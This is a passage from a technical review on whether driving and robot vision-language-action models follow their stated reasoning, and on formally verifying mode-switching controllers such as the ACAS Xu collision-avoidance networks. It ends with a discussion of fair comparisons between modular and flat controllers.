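| | AutoVLA, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory ends on the announced side | 187 of 202 | 66 of 74 | 71 of 155 |
| Decision replaced by one from another scene | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
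| Reasoning deleted | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.37 | 2.58 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA resembles the invented robot. In the DriveLM scenes where it announced left or right, it went that way 93% of the time, but inserting a decision from another scene moved its trajectory only about a centimetre more than a paraphrase did. Deleting the text had a much larger effect, so the network depends on having some text there but depends little on the decision in it. However, the researchers edited only the part of AutoVLA's reasoning that justifies the action, so the rest of the text could still have pointed to the original decision.

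Alpamayo-1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, shows the reverse. Its trajectory responded more to changes in meaning, but it ended on the announced side less than half the time. The typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were 0.01 m apart, so the two labels appear to refer to the same behaviour.

That last result may be partly an artefact of how Manalu and colleagues judged direction, which was by where the trajectory ended. Many of the model's announcements are small moves such as "nudge right", and on a road that curves left, a car can nudge right within its lane and still end up to the left. Their editing test measures the distance between two trajectories, which shows that the car's plan changed but not whether it changed in the announced direction.

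They also edited the images to remove an object that the model had named as its reason for acting. The model's new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but its new trajectory did not always follow that reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports no statistical correlation between language and action across 13 models. When given an explicit "what if" about the scene, most of the models either over-reacted or kept their original trajectory.

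### Training a car to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the action, and faithful if it reflects how the policy arrived at the action. They first asked whether the two properties improve together when reinforcement learning makes a driving policy better.

Foutter and colleagues compared an Alpamayo model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving samples. An annotator judged whether the explanation had changed and whether each explanation fitted the scene. The researchers also recorded which version of the model produced a trajectory closer to the human driver's. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the new explanation was better, but it also often improved when the explanation was unchanged or worse. The trained model did worse only where the explanation had changed and neither explanation fitted the scene. The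 200 samples were split into six categories, so some groups must be small, and the researchers call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

They then trained their own planner. It writes a description of the scene, a justification, and a pair of decisions from a fixed list, such as "yield" and "lane keeping". These decisions are modes in the sense used here. The planner then outputs a trajectory of 24 points. Five checks compare the parts:

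| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | Does the description fit the camera image? |
| Scene description and justification | Does the justification follow from the description? |
| Justification and decision | Does the decision fit the justification? |
| Decision and trajectory | Does the trajectory carry out the decision? |
| Justification and trajectory | Does the trajectory do what the justification describes? |

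A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. To run them during training, the researchers built Pinocchio, a critic that estimates the probability that each pair is consistent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the critic's 40,000 training examples, some of which contained deliberately planted contradictions. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against Gemini's labels was 87%.

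Training rewarded the planner for a small trajectory error, a correct format and high scores from Pinocchio. On about 20,000 held-out scenarios from Germany, 61.4% of its traces passed all five checks, compared with 57.5% for a planner rewarded by comparing its reasoning with an expert's and 43.4% for one trained on trajectory error alone. The paper reports these gains as 4% and 18%, but they are percentage points. The planner rewarded with Pinocchio's scores had an average trajectory error about 4% higher than the one trained on trajectory error alone.

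Gemini also scored these final results, so a planner trained on a critic that imitates Gemini had an advantage. The improvement was largest in how well the trajectory matched the text, but the planner trained on expert reasoning did better at fitting the text to the image.

A harder test used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The new planner recognised the hazard and responded to it consistently in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The reported 1.6-fold gain amounts to about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The trajectories alone give somewhat better evidence, since 31.8% of the new planner's were appropriate to the hazard, compared with 15.4% of Alpamayo's.

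### Why consistency does not prove control

Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy passes all five checks if the judge is perfect. They also point out that an unfaithful policy can pass them too. Suppose a network detects a pedestrian, and this detection causes it both to write "yield" and to brake. The network passes every check. If somebody overwrites "yield" with "keep speed" and the car brakes just as hard, the text did not affect the braking.

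The checks compare finished text with a finished trajectory, so they measure whether the two agree but don't test whether the text controls the trajectory. Training on them has the same problem, because the reward rises just as much if the text better describes what the car was going to do anyway as it does if the trajectory starts to follow the text.

A second training method shows how easily this can happen. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) worked with a robot arm that pushes blocks around a table. A high-level model writes a subtask, and a low-level model turns it into movements. The researchers sampled several pairs of subtask and movement, used a separate network to score how well each pair matched, and trained the system to prefer the highest-scoring pair to the lowest-scoring one.

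This training changed only the high-level model, so it could change what the robot announced but not how the low-level model responded to an announcement. Movement error barely changed, from 0.164 to 0.163. The announcements shared fewer words with human descriptions than before, but their measured similarity in meaning stayed almost the same. The low-level model also receives the overall instruction, so it could act on that instead of the subtask. Wulff and colleagues did not run an intervention test, so the study can't show whether the arm follows its announcements.

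### Swapping the objects in a robot's reasoning

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a simulated robot arm controlled by a model called DeepThinkVLA. The model writes a short text about the scene and its next movement, then produces ten steps of action. The researchers replaced object names, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". They could do this in the instruction, the reasoning, or both.

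They used ten tasks that all take place in the same scene. The image is therefore compatible with every task, and only language determines which one the robot should do. Each row of the table covers 600 attempts, and success always means completing the original task:

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 97.3% |
| correct | objects swapped | 76.5% |
| objects swapped | written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
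| objects swapped | correct, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ in the reasoning. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved. Since the inserted reasoning was the only input that still named the right goal, it must have influenced the movements.

The inserted text had less influence than the researchers expected. They had predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below normal, but it was 38 points below. Either the instruction still steered the robot towards the wrong object, or the conflict between the two texts disrupted the network. The inserted text also contained duplicate formatting markers, and nobody measured their effect on success.

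The effect depends on what else reveals the goal. In an earlier round of tests, swapping objects in the reasoning alone lowered performance by 19.3 points on these tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets, where the scene or the standard form of the task reveals more of the goal. An intervention test run only in scenes with one obvious action would therefore underestimate how much the announcement matters elsewhere.

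### Correcting the reasoning while the robot runs

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested the same robot model and reached a less favourable result. Their monitor, TRUST, reads the reasoning as the policy generates it and estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct. When the estimate falls too low, TRUST steers the policy towards words more likely to lead to a correct text, without changing the policy itself.

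TRUST made the robot's reasoning more accurate. An AI judge rated 90.2% of the robot's claims about whether it was holding an object as correct, up from 69.3%. But the success rate over 1,509 attempts barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a separate test on 100 episodes, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. It also succeeded 91% of the time when the stated action was reversed, such as "release" for "grasp". None of these differences is statistically significant.

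The two studies may be compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the robot could find its goal without the reasoning. They also mostly changed claims about grasping and movement, which the robot can check against its camera images, while Trinh and colleagues changed the name of the target. These differences don't fully explain the results, because Karnik and colleagues also altered object names and saw no drop. They ran fewer episodes than Trinh and colleagues and used scenes with changed lighting, textures and clutter.

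They also compared stated intentions with the gripper's movement. After the robot announced a grasp or release, the gripper moved as announced 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise stayed still. The low figure is partly due to timing, because the robot announced one of these intentions in 81% of its texts, including many written while the arm was presumably still on its way or already holding the object. Timing explains the releases less well, since the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened after the robot announced one.

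TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning in the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions in 300 difficult simulated clips fell from 46 to 32. Karnik and colleagues conclude that the car acts on corrected reasoning and the robot arm mostly doesn't.

The collision result is weaker than it looks. The researchers selected clips on which the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded route, so a second run might bring some improvement by luck alone. Over all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, and the 588 clips outside this selection had six more collisions with TRUST than without it. However, picking the best of four complete texts did not reduce collisions on the selected clips, which suggests that luck is not the whole explanation.

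The evidence on braking is also weak. With TRUST, the car announced braking 6,066 times instead of 2,701, and the total change in speed after these announcements went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. If those totals are sums over all the announcements, the car slowed by less than half a centimetre per second after the average announcement. Most of the increase would come from the larger number of announcements, with little change in how strongly the car responded to each one.

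### Choosing actions that fit the plan

A designer can also leave the text alone and check the action. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found that their robot model wrote correct plans for all the familiar tasks in one test set, and that most failures came from movements that did not carry out the plan. Their method has three steps:

1. The policy writes the next step of the plan and proposes ten sequences of actions for it.
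2. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
3. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot runs the first sequence that passes.

The success rate was 94–97% on familiar tasks and stayed above 91% when the researchers reworded the instructions. It fell to 45% when they changed the camera angle and background, but this was more than 17 points above the next-best method. On new combinations of familiar skills, the gain over earlier work was up to 15%.

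This kind of selection gives the plan control over the action, even if the network itself responds only weakly to the plan. If somebody overwrites the plan, the checker will accept different sequences, but it can choose only from what the policy proposes. If the invented delivery robot had an independent 40% chance of obeying on each try, it would obey at least once in ten tries in $1 - 0.6^{10} = 99.4\%$ of encounters. If it instead always obeyed in 40% of encounters and never in the rest, ten tries would still succeed in only 40% of encounters.

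### What each remedy gives up

Hiding part of the observation from the low-level policy gives the strongest guarantee that the mode controls the behaviour, because information the policy never receives can't override the mode. Foutter and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the action depends only on the last stage of the reasoning, but they did not build such a policy, so how well it would perform is unknown. A policy that moves a robot hand towards a cup needs to observe the cup, but a designer can still hide other information, for instance by withholding the overall task or by giving a "grasp" mode only the image region around its target. The policy then can't react to anything outside that region, such as a child's hand approaching from the side, so another part of the controller has to detect it.

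Training for alignment keeps all the information available and adds no work at run time, but it guarantees nothing about any particular action. The training also has to reward the controller for obeying the announced mode, not just for agreeing with it. Foutter and colleagues tried a reward based on swapped reasoning, and 43.9% of the resulting traces passed all five checks, almost the same as without that reward. They did not report whether the planner became more obedient, which was the reward's purpose.

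Checking at run time works on a policy that can't be retrained, but it takes extra time and is only as good as the checker. TRUST checks whether the text is right, so it would miss a robot that announces the correct action and does something else. Wu and colleagues' method catches that mismatch, but it needs an accurate simulator or a learned model of the world, and the tests used the simulator itself as the predictor. A short list of modes makes the check much simpler. If the announcement is "turn right", a few lines of code can test whether the planned trajectory bends to the right of the lane, and switch the car to its fallback mode if it doesn't.

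All three remedies make the controller depend more on its announcement, which helps only if the announcement is right. Swapping the objects in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning lowered its score by 20.8 points even though the instruction was correct, so anyone who can change that text can misdirect the robot. In the tests by Karnik and colleagues, about 30% of the same model's claims about whether it was holding something were wrong, yet it completed 79% of its tasks. It would probably have dropped more objects if its actions had followed those claims more closely.

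## Verifying each mode and the switches between them

A proof covers every state its assumptions allow, so it can rule out failures too rare to show up in intervention tests, which cover only the scenes somebody tries. For a controller with modes, the proof has to cover the behaviour inside each mode, the switches, and how the two combine over time. Closed-loop verification proves a property of how the controller and the system it steers behave together over time, rather than a property of single outputs.

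### Modes with motion inside them

The standard model for this verification is the hybrid automaton, a state machine with continuous motion inside each mode. It adds a list $x$ of continuous quantities, such as position and speed, to the modes and guards described earlier. Each mode $m$ has an equation of motion and a condition for staying in it. A switch may have a reset, which changes $x$ at the moment of switching.

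If a network $\pi_m$ chooses the actions in mode $m$, and $g$ describes the physics, the motion in that mode is

$$\dot{x} = g(x, \pi_m(x)).$$

The network is now part of the equation of motion, which is why closed-loop proofs are harder than proofs about the network alone.

### The order of proof

Suppose the car ahead of the invented car holds a steady speed. Let $d$ be the gap between them in metres and $v$ the speed at which the gap is closing. In following mode, the invented car brakes at 4 m/s² until the gap stops shrinking.

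Braking at 4 m/s² from a closing speed of $v$ m/s uses up $v^2/(2 \times 4) = v^2/8$ metres of the gap, so following mode avoids a crash if it starts with a larger gap than that. Cruising mode can't cause a crash while the gap is above its 40 m threshold.

**At each switch.** The next task is to find the states in which the car can enter following mode. If it is closing at 10 m/s, braking takes 12.5 m of the 40 m available. If it is doing 30 m/s behind a lorry doing 10 m/s, braking takes 50 m, and the car crashes. Both modes work as designed, but the guard triggers following mode too late. Changing the guard to $d \le v^2/8 + 5$ fixes this. The extra 5 m allow for sensor error and movement between readings.

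The car may switch modes any number of times, so the proof needs an inductive invariant, a statement that, if true at the start, stays true through every mode and every switch. Here the invariant is that $d \ge v^2/8$ whenever the gap is closing. In cruising mode, the new guard triggers braking before the invariant can fail. During braking, $d$ and $v^2/8$ both fall at the rate $v$, so their difference stays constant. Switching modes changes neither quantity. The proof does not cover a lorry that brakes.

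### Stable modes with unstable switching

A good property of every mode can still disappear when the controller switches between them. Suppose two quantities, $x$ and $y$, should settle at zero, and the controller has two modes:

$$A:\; \begin{pmatrix}\dot x\\ \dot y\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.1 & 1\\ -10 & -0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\ y\end{pmatrix} \qquad B:\; \begin{pmatrix}\dot x\\ \dot y\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.1 & 10\\ -1 & -0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\ y\end{pmatrix}$$

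Each mode alone is stable. For $A$, let $V_A = 10x^2 + y^2$. Its rate of change is

$$20x(-0.1x + y) + 2y(-10x - 0.1y) = -2x^2 - 0.2y^2 = -0.2\,V_A,$$

so $V_A$ shrinks steadily towards zero. The same holds for $V_B = x^2 + 10y^2$ in mode $B$. Both modes spiral clockwise into the centre, but the spiral of $A$ is about three times as tall as it is wide, and the spiral of $B$ is about three times as wide as it is tall.

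A quarter turn takes $(\pi/2)/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.50$ time units in either mode. Start at $(1, 0)$ in mode $A$. After a quarter turn the system is at $(0, -3.01)$, the top of the tall spiral turned upside down. If the controller now switches to $B$, the next quarter turn ends at $(-9.05, 0)$. Each quarter turn multiplies the distance from rest by

$$\sqrt{10}\; e^{-0.1 \times 0.497} \approx 3.01.$$

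The controller uses $A$ while $x$ and $y$ have opposite signs and $B$ while they have the same sign. After one full turn, about two time units, the system is 82 times as far from rest as it was at the start. If the two modes are swapped, the distance instead shrinks by a factor of about 3.3 every quarter turn. Proving properties of each mode separately can't distinguish these two controllers.

### Dwell time

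The designer can prevent the growth by requiring a minimum stay in each mode, known as a dwell time. Let $r$ be the distance from rest. Since $r^2 \le V_A \le 10r^2$, a stay of length $T$ in mode $A$ gives

$$r(T)^2 \le V_A(T) = e^{-0.2T}\,V_A(0) \le 10\,e^{-0.2T}\,r(0)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(T) \le \sqrt{10}\;e^{-0.1T}\,r(0).$$

The same bound holds for $B$. The factor is below 1 if

$$T > \frac{\ln 10}{0.2} \approx 11.5.$$

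If the system stays in each mode for at least 12 units, the distance shrinks by at least 5% over each stay, so the system settles regardless of what else determines when it switches. The distance can still briefly triple early in a stay.

The bound is almost exact for this pair of modes, because stays of 11.42 units, or 23 quarter turns, still increase the distance by about 0.9% each. But much shorter stays can be harmless if they are timed well. A stay of exactly half a turn, about one unit, always reduces the distance by about 10%. The dwell time protects against the worst timing, which a particular controller may never produce. The dwell time also only has to hold on average, because a long stay makes up for a short one.

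A minimum stay limits switching by time, much as hysteresis limits it by distance, and it has a similar drawback. A controller that must stay in a mode for 12 seconds can't switch modes to respond to an emergency in the eleventh. The designer can exempt switches to the fallback mode, but the proof then needs a limit on how often the controller enters it. Another solution is to find one measure that shrinks in every mode, which makes switching safe at any time, but no such measure exists for $A$ and $B$.

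When the in-mode controllers are networks, a measure like $V_A$ can't be obtained directly from a matrix. A second network can learn one, but that network must then be verified too, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

### What Reluplex proves about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu fits the hybrid model well because each advisory sets the turn rate until a network chooses the next one. The early proofs covered only the network's choice of advisory.

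*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for questions about one network $f$. Given a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs, it determines whether

$$\exists\, x \in X : f(x) \in Y.$$

One such property requires the network to advise a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Each hidden unit outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it is one of two linear functions, depending on the sign of $z$. With 300 units, there are up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of these cases. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear constraints and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. It either returns an input that violates the property or proves that none exists.

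These properties are still a standard test for solvers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses ten of them, four on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In the original study, the solver took from seconds to days per problem and did not finish some.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties sanity checks that do not guarantee safety over time. A network can advise the required turn but choose the direction that leads to a collision. A different network can also run a second later and undo a good first turn.

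A network that fails a check on single outputs will not necessarily cause a collision. Irfan, Julian and colleagues examined 50 networks for a related system in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. For some inputs, a slight change altered the advisory. In a closed-loop analysis, they still found that an aircraft following the advisories would avoid a collision, under their assumptions about how aircraft move.

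### Safe regions for each advisory

An engineer can check whether a single advisory could lead to a collision by working out in advance where each advisory is safe. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) did this in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* for the airliner version, which tells pilots to climb or descend. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

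Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, 8.05 ft/s², until the aircraft reaches that rate. Once it has, the height gained after $t$ seconds is

$$25t - \frac{25^2}{2 \times 8.05} = 25t - 38.8 \text{ feet}.$$

The change in height passes 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe against an intruder flying level at the same height if the aircraft are at least 5.6 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

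Jeannin and colleagues derived general formulas for these regions and used them in a hybrid model. In each round, the system keeps its advisory or picks a new one that is safe for the current positions, and the pilot then flies as advised. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that no collision occurs over any number of rounds. The proof does not depend on how the system chooses among the safe advisories, so it would also cover a network that chose only from them.

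Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with the real table. With a pilot delay of three seconds, the table's advisory was safe, or no safe one existed, at 97.7% of points. At the other 15 billion points, the table gave an advisory outside its safe region although a safe one was available. In one case, two aircraft were about to pass safely through each other's altitude, but the advisory "do not climb" stopped the climb and put them on a collision course. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers then began improving.

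Many of the 15 billion may be false alarms, because the model assumes the pilot follows an advisory forever, while the real system can reverse or strengthen it a few seconds later. The comparison also covered only grid points. The system interpolates between them, so an advisory that isn't best at any corner of a cell can be best in the middle.

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, accounted for later changes to an advisory. They call an advisory "safeable" if the pilot can follow it for one second and still avoid a collision by then following the strongest reversal or strengthening. If the system gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an intruder that starts in a safeable region never causes a collision. Verifying the whole encounter therefore requires checking only single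 outputs, which Reluplex can do.

They tested VerticalCAS, the simplified vertical system for which Christensen and colleagues later built a safety net. It has one network for each of nine possible previous advisories. Reluplex needs regions with straight edges, so they replaced the curved edges with straight lines, which slightly enlarged the unsafe region. About 9% of the queries produced a counterexample, and in two thirds of those the network had advised "clear of conflict".

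Some counterexamples were serious, such as a network advising "clear of conflict" when a collision was imminent. Others came from the proof's strictness. In places, the unsafe regions for climbing and descending meet at a single point, so a network passes only if it switches advisories exactly there. A designer could place a hand-written guard at that point, but a learned boundary is always slightly off. The researchers proposed checking only the states where at least two advisories are safeable.

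### Following every reachable state forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer dropped the regions and calculated where an encounter can lead:

1. Divide the possible states into small cells. For each cell and each network, find every advisory the network could give there.
2. Mark the cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each marked cell and each possible advisory, calculate where the aircraft could be a second later, and mark every cell that this region touches.
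4. Repeat until a collision cell is marked or the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing without a collision, the system is safe for all future time. The method always rounds outwards, so its proofs hold for the real networks, but it may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

VerticalCAS passed verification for an intruder in level flight, even when the aircraft's acceleration could differ from the assumed value by 5 ft/s². HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, passed with speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second and kept the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof failed when turn rates could differ even slightly from their assumed values, but networks retrained to give more alerts passed with differences of up to 0.2 degrees per second.

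In VerticalCAS, collisions became reachable when the pilot took three seconds to respond. Suppose the intruder is just above and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The aircraft climbs past the intruder, so the system reverses its advice to a climb, and the delay can cause the same problem again. The researchers added a written rule that blocks a second reversal, and after that no collision was reachable. The fault was in the switching, so they did not have to retrain the networks.

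### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 prototype networks over their full range of speeds, under assumptions that favour the system. Sensors are perfect and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, so noise or slow pilots cannot explain a failure. Both aircraft keep their speed, the intruder flies straight, and the model checks for collisions once a second.

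They round each state to a grid before it enters the network, so the network has only finitely many possible inputs and a computer can simply run it on each. The search starts from the collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into small sets, each with a previous advisory $a$.
2. Calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier, given that they flew under $a$.
3. For each of the five advisories that could have come before $a$, run the matching network on the grid states in that earlier region. Keep the states where it outputs $a$.
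4. Repeat from these states. If none remain, that collision is unreachable. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision.

The researchers then replay the path on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, the researchers make the grid finer and search again.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, a slow aircraft starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but still can't get out of the way. Alerting at a greater distance might prevent this. In a more worrying encounter, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back toward that path.

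A third, lasting 159 seconds, involves a bad switch. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and its measured direction jumps from $-180$ to $180$ degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite extremes. Bak and Tran consider this a strong candidate for the cause.

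Random simulation would probably have missed the more extreme cases. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, an average of 17 out of every 1.5 million simulated encounters ended in a collision. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. In 150 million encounters that started at different altitudes, no aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second collided, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

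The method also produced a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but the proof covers only the version with rounded inputs. To rely on it, an engineer would have to round the inputs in flight too, as in the systems of Christensen and colleagues.

### How modes divide the proof

Every step of these proofs has a separate case for each network that could be running, because the previous advisory determines which one runs. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (2021), which checked selected encounters, lists this switching as one reason the system is hard to analyse.

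With five advisories, there are $5^n$ possible sequences in $n$ seconds, or about 10 million in ten seconds and $10^{111}$ in the 159-second encounter. The backward search avoids most of them because the networks would never issue the advisories in that order. The forward method merges sequences that lead to the same cell and the same last advisory, because the same things can happen next. It therefore needs to store only the reachable pairs of cell and advisory.

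Merging works only if the mode contains everything relevant about the past. When the pilot may respond three seconds late, the last three advisories all matter, so each cell in VerticalCAS could have up to $9^3 = 729$ combinations instead of 9.

A minimum stay in each mode also reduces the number of possible mode sequences. Over 20 decisions, five modes allow about 95 trillion sequences, but only 2,225 if each stay must last at least five decisions.

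An ordinary recurrent network is harder to verify because the verifier has to work out which states its continuous memory can reach. Marzari and colleagues explain that current methods include unreachable states, which leads to false counterexamples or overly cautious results. Listing the modes explicitly removes this difficulty, but the network inside each mode remains as hard to analyse as before.

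### Proving options and stages separately

The order of proof used for the car also suits options and reward machines. For each stage $u$, the designer chooses a set $E_u$ of entry states and proves that the in-mode controller, starting anywhere in $E_u$, stays safe and finishes in the next stage's entry set. This adds a safety proof to the condition that each option must end where another can start. For the coffee task, one proof would show that the agent gets from any starting cell to a coffee station without touching a decoration, and another that it gets from any coffee station to the office. A sequence of ten stages needs ten such proofs, and a designer who retrains one controller has to repeat only the proof for that controller.

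Compositional verification would be especially useful for the robot systems that *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes, in which an automaton guides several low-level policies and a graph search puts them in a suitable order at run time. If every policy has a proof and the entry sets match, the proofs cover every route the search can choose.

The alternative is to combine the controller, the environment and an automaton for the requirements into one model. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original system. For example, ten independent requirements with two states each multiply the number of states by 1,024.

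Recent work brings neural controllers into theorem provers. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses the successor to Jeannin and colleagues' prover, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) addresses composition directly. But there is no established record of how many learned options or reward-machine stages such proofs can handle. The best figures still come from collision avoidance:

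| Study | System | Size of the analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeannin and colleagues | ACAS X table for airliners | 648.6 billion table points | unsafe choice at 2.3% |
| Julian and colleagues | VerticalCAS, 9 networks of 270 units | 42,032 queries, 11 hours on 9 threads | 3,957 counterexamples |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | VerticalCAS, 9 networks of 125 units | 52.5 million queries, 5.5 processor-hours | safe |
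| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS, 40 networks of 125 units | 14.8 billion queries, 227 processor-hours | safe at fixed speeds |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu prototype, 45 networks of 300 units | 1.27 million sets of collision states | unsafe |
| Bak and Tran | the same, fast aircraft only | 3.7 million cases, 32 minutes | safe with rounded inputs |

### Where current tools stop

All the networks in the table are tiny, and their inputs are a few exact numbers. Tools that verify single outputs can now handle much larger networks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that these tools calculate bounds on a network's outputs in parallel on graphics processors. Closed-loop methods that write the network and the physics as one exact optimisation problem do not scale to large networks. The paper aims to bring the two kinds of verification into one framework.

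Only three of the tools and methods that Marzari and colleagues compare analyze more than one step. The field has no standard benchmark for multi-step proofs, so it is hard to say which method is best. Even for single outputs, exact answers can be slow to compute. Finding every unsafe input of a vertical collision-avoidance network took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

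Most methods also need a known model of the physics. A simple model exists for an aircraft in steady flight, but not for a robot hand closing around a wet cup. Such robots often use transformers, which contain operations that the case-splitting in Reluplex can't represent exactly. For the cooking robot, an engineer could prove that the written guard on adding salt follows the record, but not that the arm will keep the pan on the stove.

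## Measuring what the structure costs

Explicit modes make a controller easier to verify and display, but they may also make it perform worse. An engineer can find out how much worse only by comparing it with a good controller that has no modes. In many published comparisons, the two controllers had different inputs, rewards or amounts of tuning, so the results can't isolate the effect of the modes.

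### A fair comparison

Let $J_{\text{modes}}$ and $J_{\text{flat}}$ be the average scores of a controller with modes and of one without. The averages cover many training runs, including those that failed to learn. The cost of the structure is

$$\text{cost} = J_{\text{flat}} - J_{\text{modes}},$$

measured once under the training conditions and once under new ones. If the first result is positive and the second negative, the structure loses some performance in familiar situations and gains some in unfamiliar ones. For some machines, memory and computing time belong in the comparison too, since they decided the design of ACAS Xu.

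Both controllers need the same observations, the same reward and about the same tuning effort. Equal observations are hard to arrange because a mode is also memory. If the parking machine beats a network without memory, the memory alone may be the reason. A third controller with no modes but some ordinary memory, such as its own last action, separates the two effects. The difference in performance between this controller and the one with modes is the effect of the mode structure. Liu and Jing's FourRooms study shows why such ablations matter, since the gain from extra options remained when every option lasted a single step.

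Some recent robot studies include control experiments of this kind. *GHOST* (2026) trains a hierarchical policy partly on human demonstrations, and adds a version trained without them to separate the benefit of hierarchy from that of more data. *VLA-OS* (2025) builds flat, integrated and two-model versions of a robot policy in one framework.

The number of training runs matters because results vary so much between seeds. If a method fails in all three of its runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 63%, since $(1-0.63)^3 \approx 0.05$. Thirty failures in thirty runs would lower that limit to just under 10%.

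### The racing program against a more cautious network

Rajabpour and colleagues revisited the experiments of four papers that had found that programs cope with new conditions better than networks do. In one set of experiments, Verma and colleagues had trained three programs and three networks on each of two tracks in the racing simulator TORCS. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column comes from the reanalysis, and its percentages are the share of networks that finished the new track among those that had learned the training track.

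| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

On the training tracks, the program was 13% and 45% slower than the original network. On the new tracks, the program finished, but the network crashed after an average of 1.6 to 3.2 km.

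Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program coped better because it drove more slowly. To test this, they changed the network's reward. If $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line, the reward at each step is

$$V\,(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|).$$

Driving faster increases the reward as long as the bracket is positive. For a car on the centre line with the original $\beta = 1$, that holds up to an angle of 45 degrees. The cautious reward uses $\beta = 0.5$, which lowers the limit to about 27 degrees, so when the car doesn't hold its line, driving faster reduces the reward much sooner.

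Most networks trained this way that learned to drive could also drive on tracks they had never seen. But only 13 of 30 learned to complete a lap of G-Track-1, and 4 of 15 learned to complete a lap of Aalborg. An engineer can discard the runs that fail on the training track, so those failures mainly waste computing time. The failures on new tracks are more worrying. About a quarter of the networks that had mastered G-Track-1 failed on G-Track-2, and nearly a third failed on E-Road.

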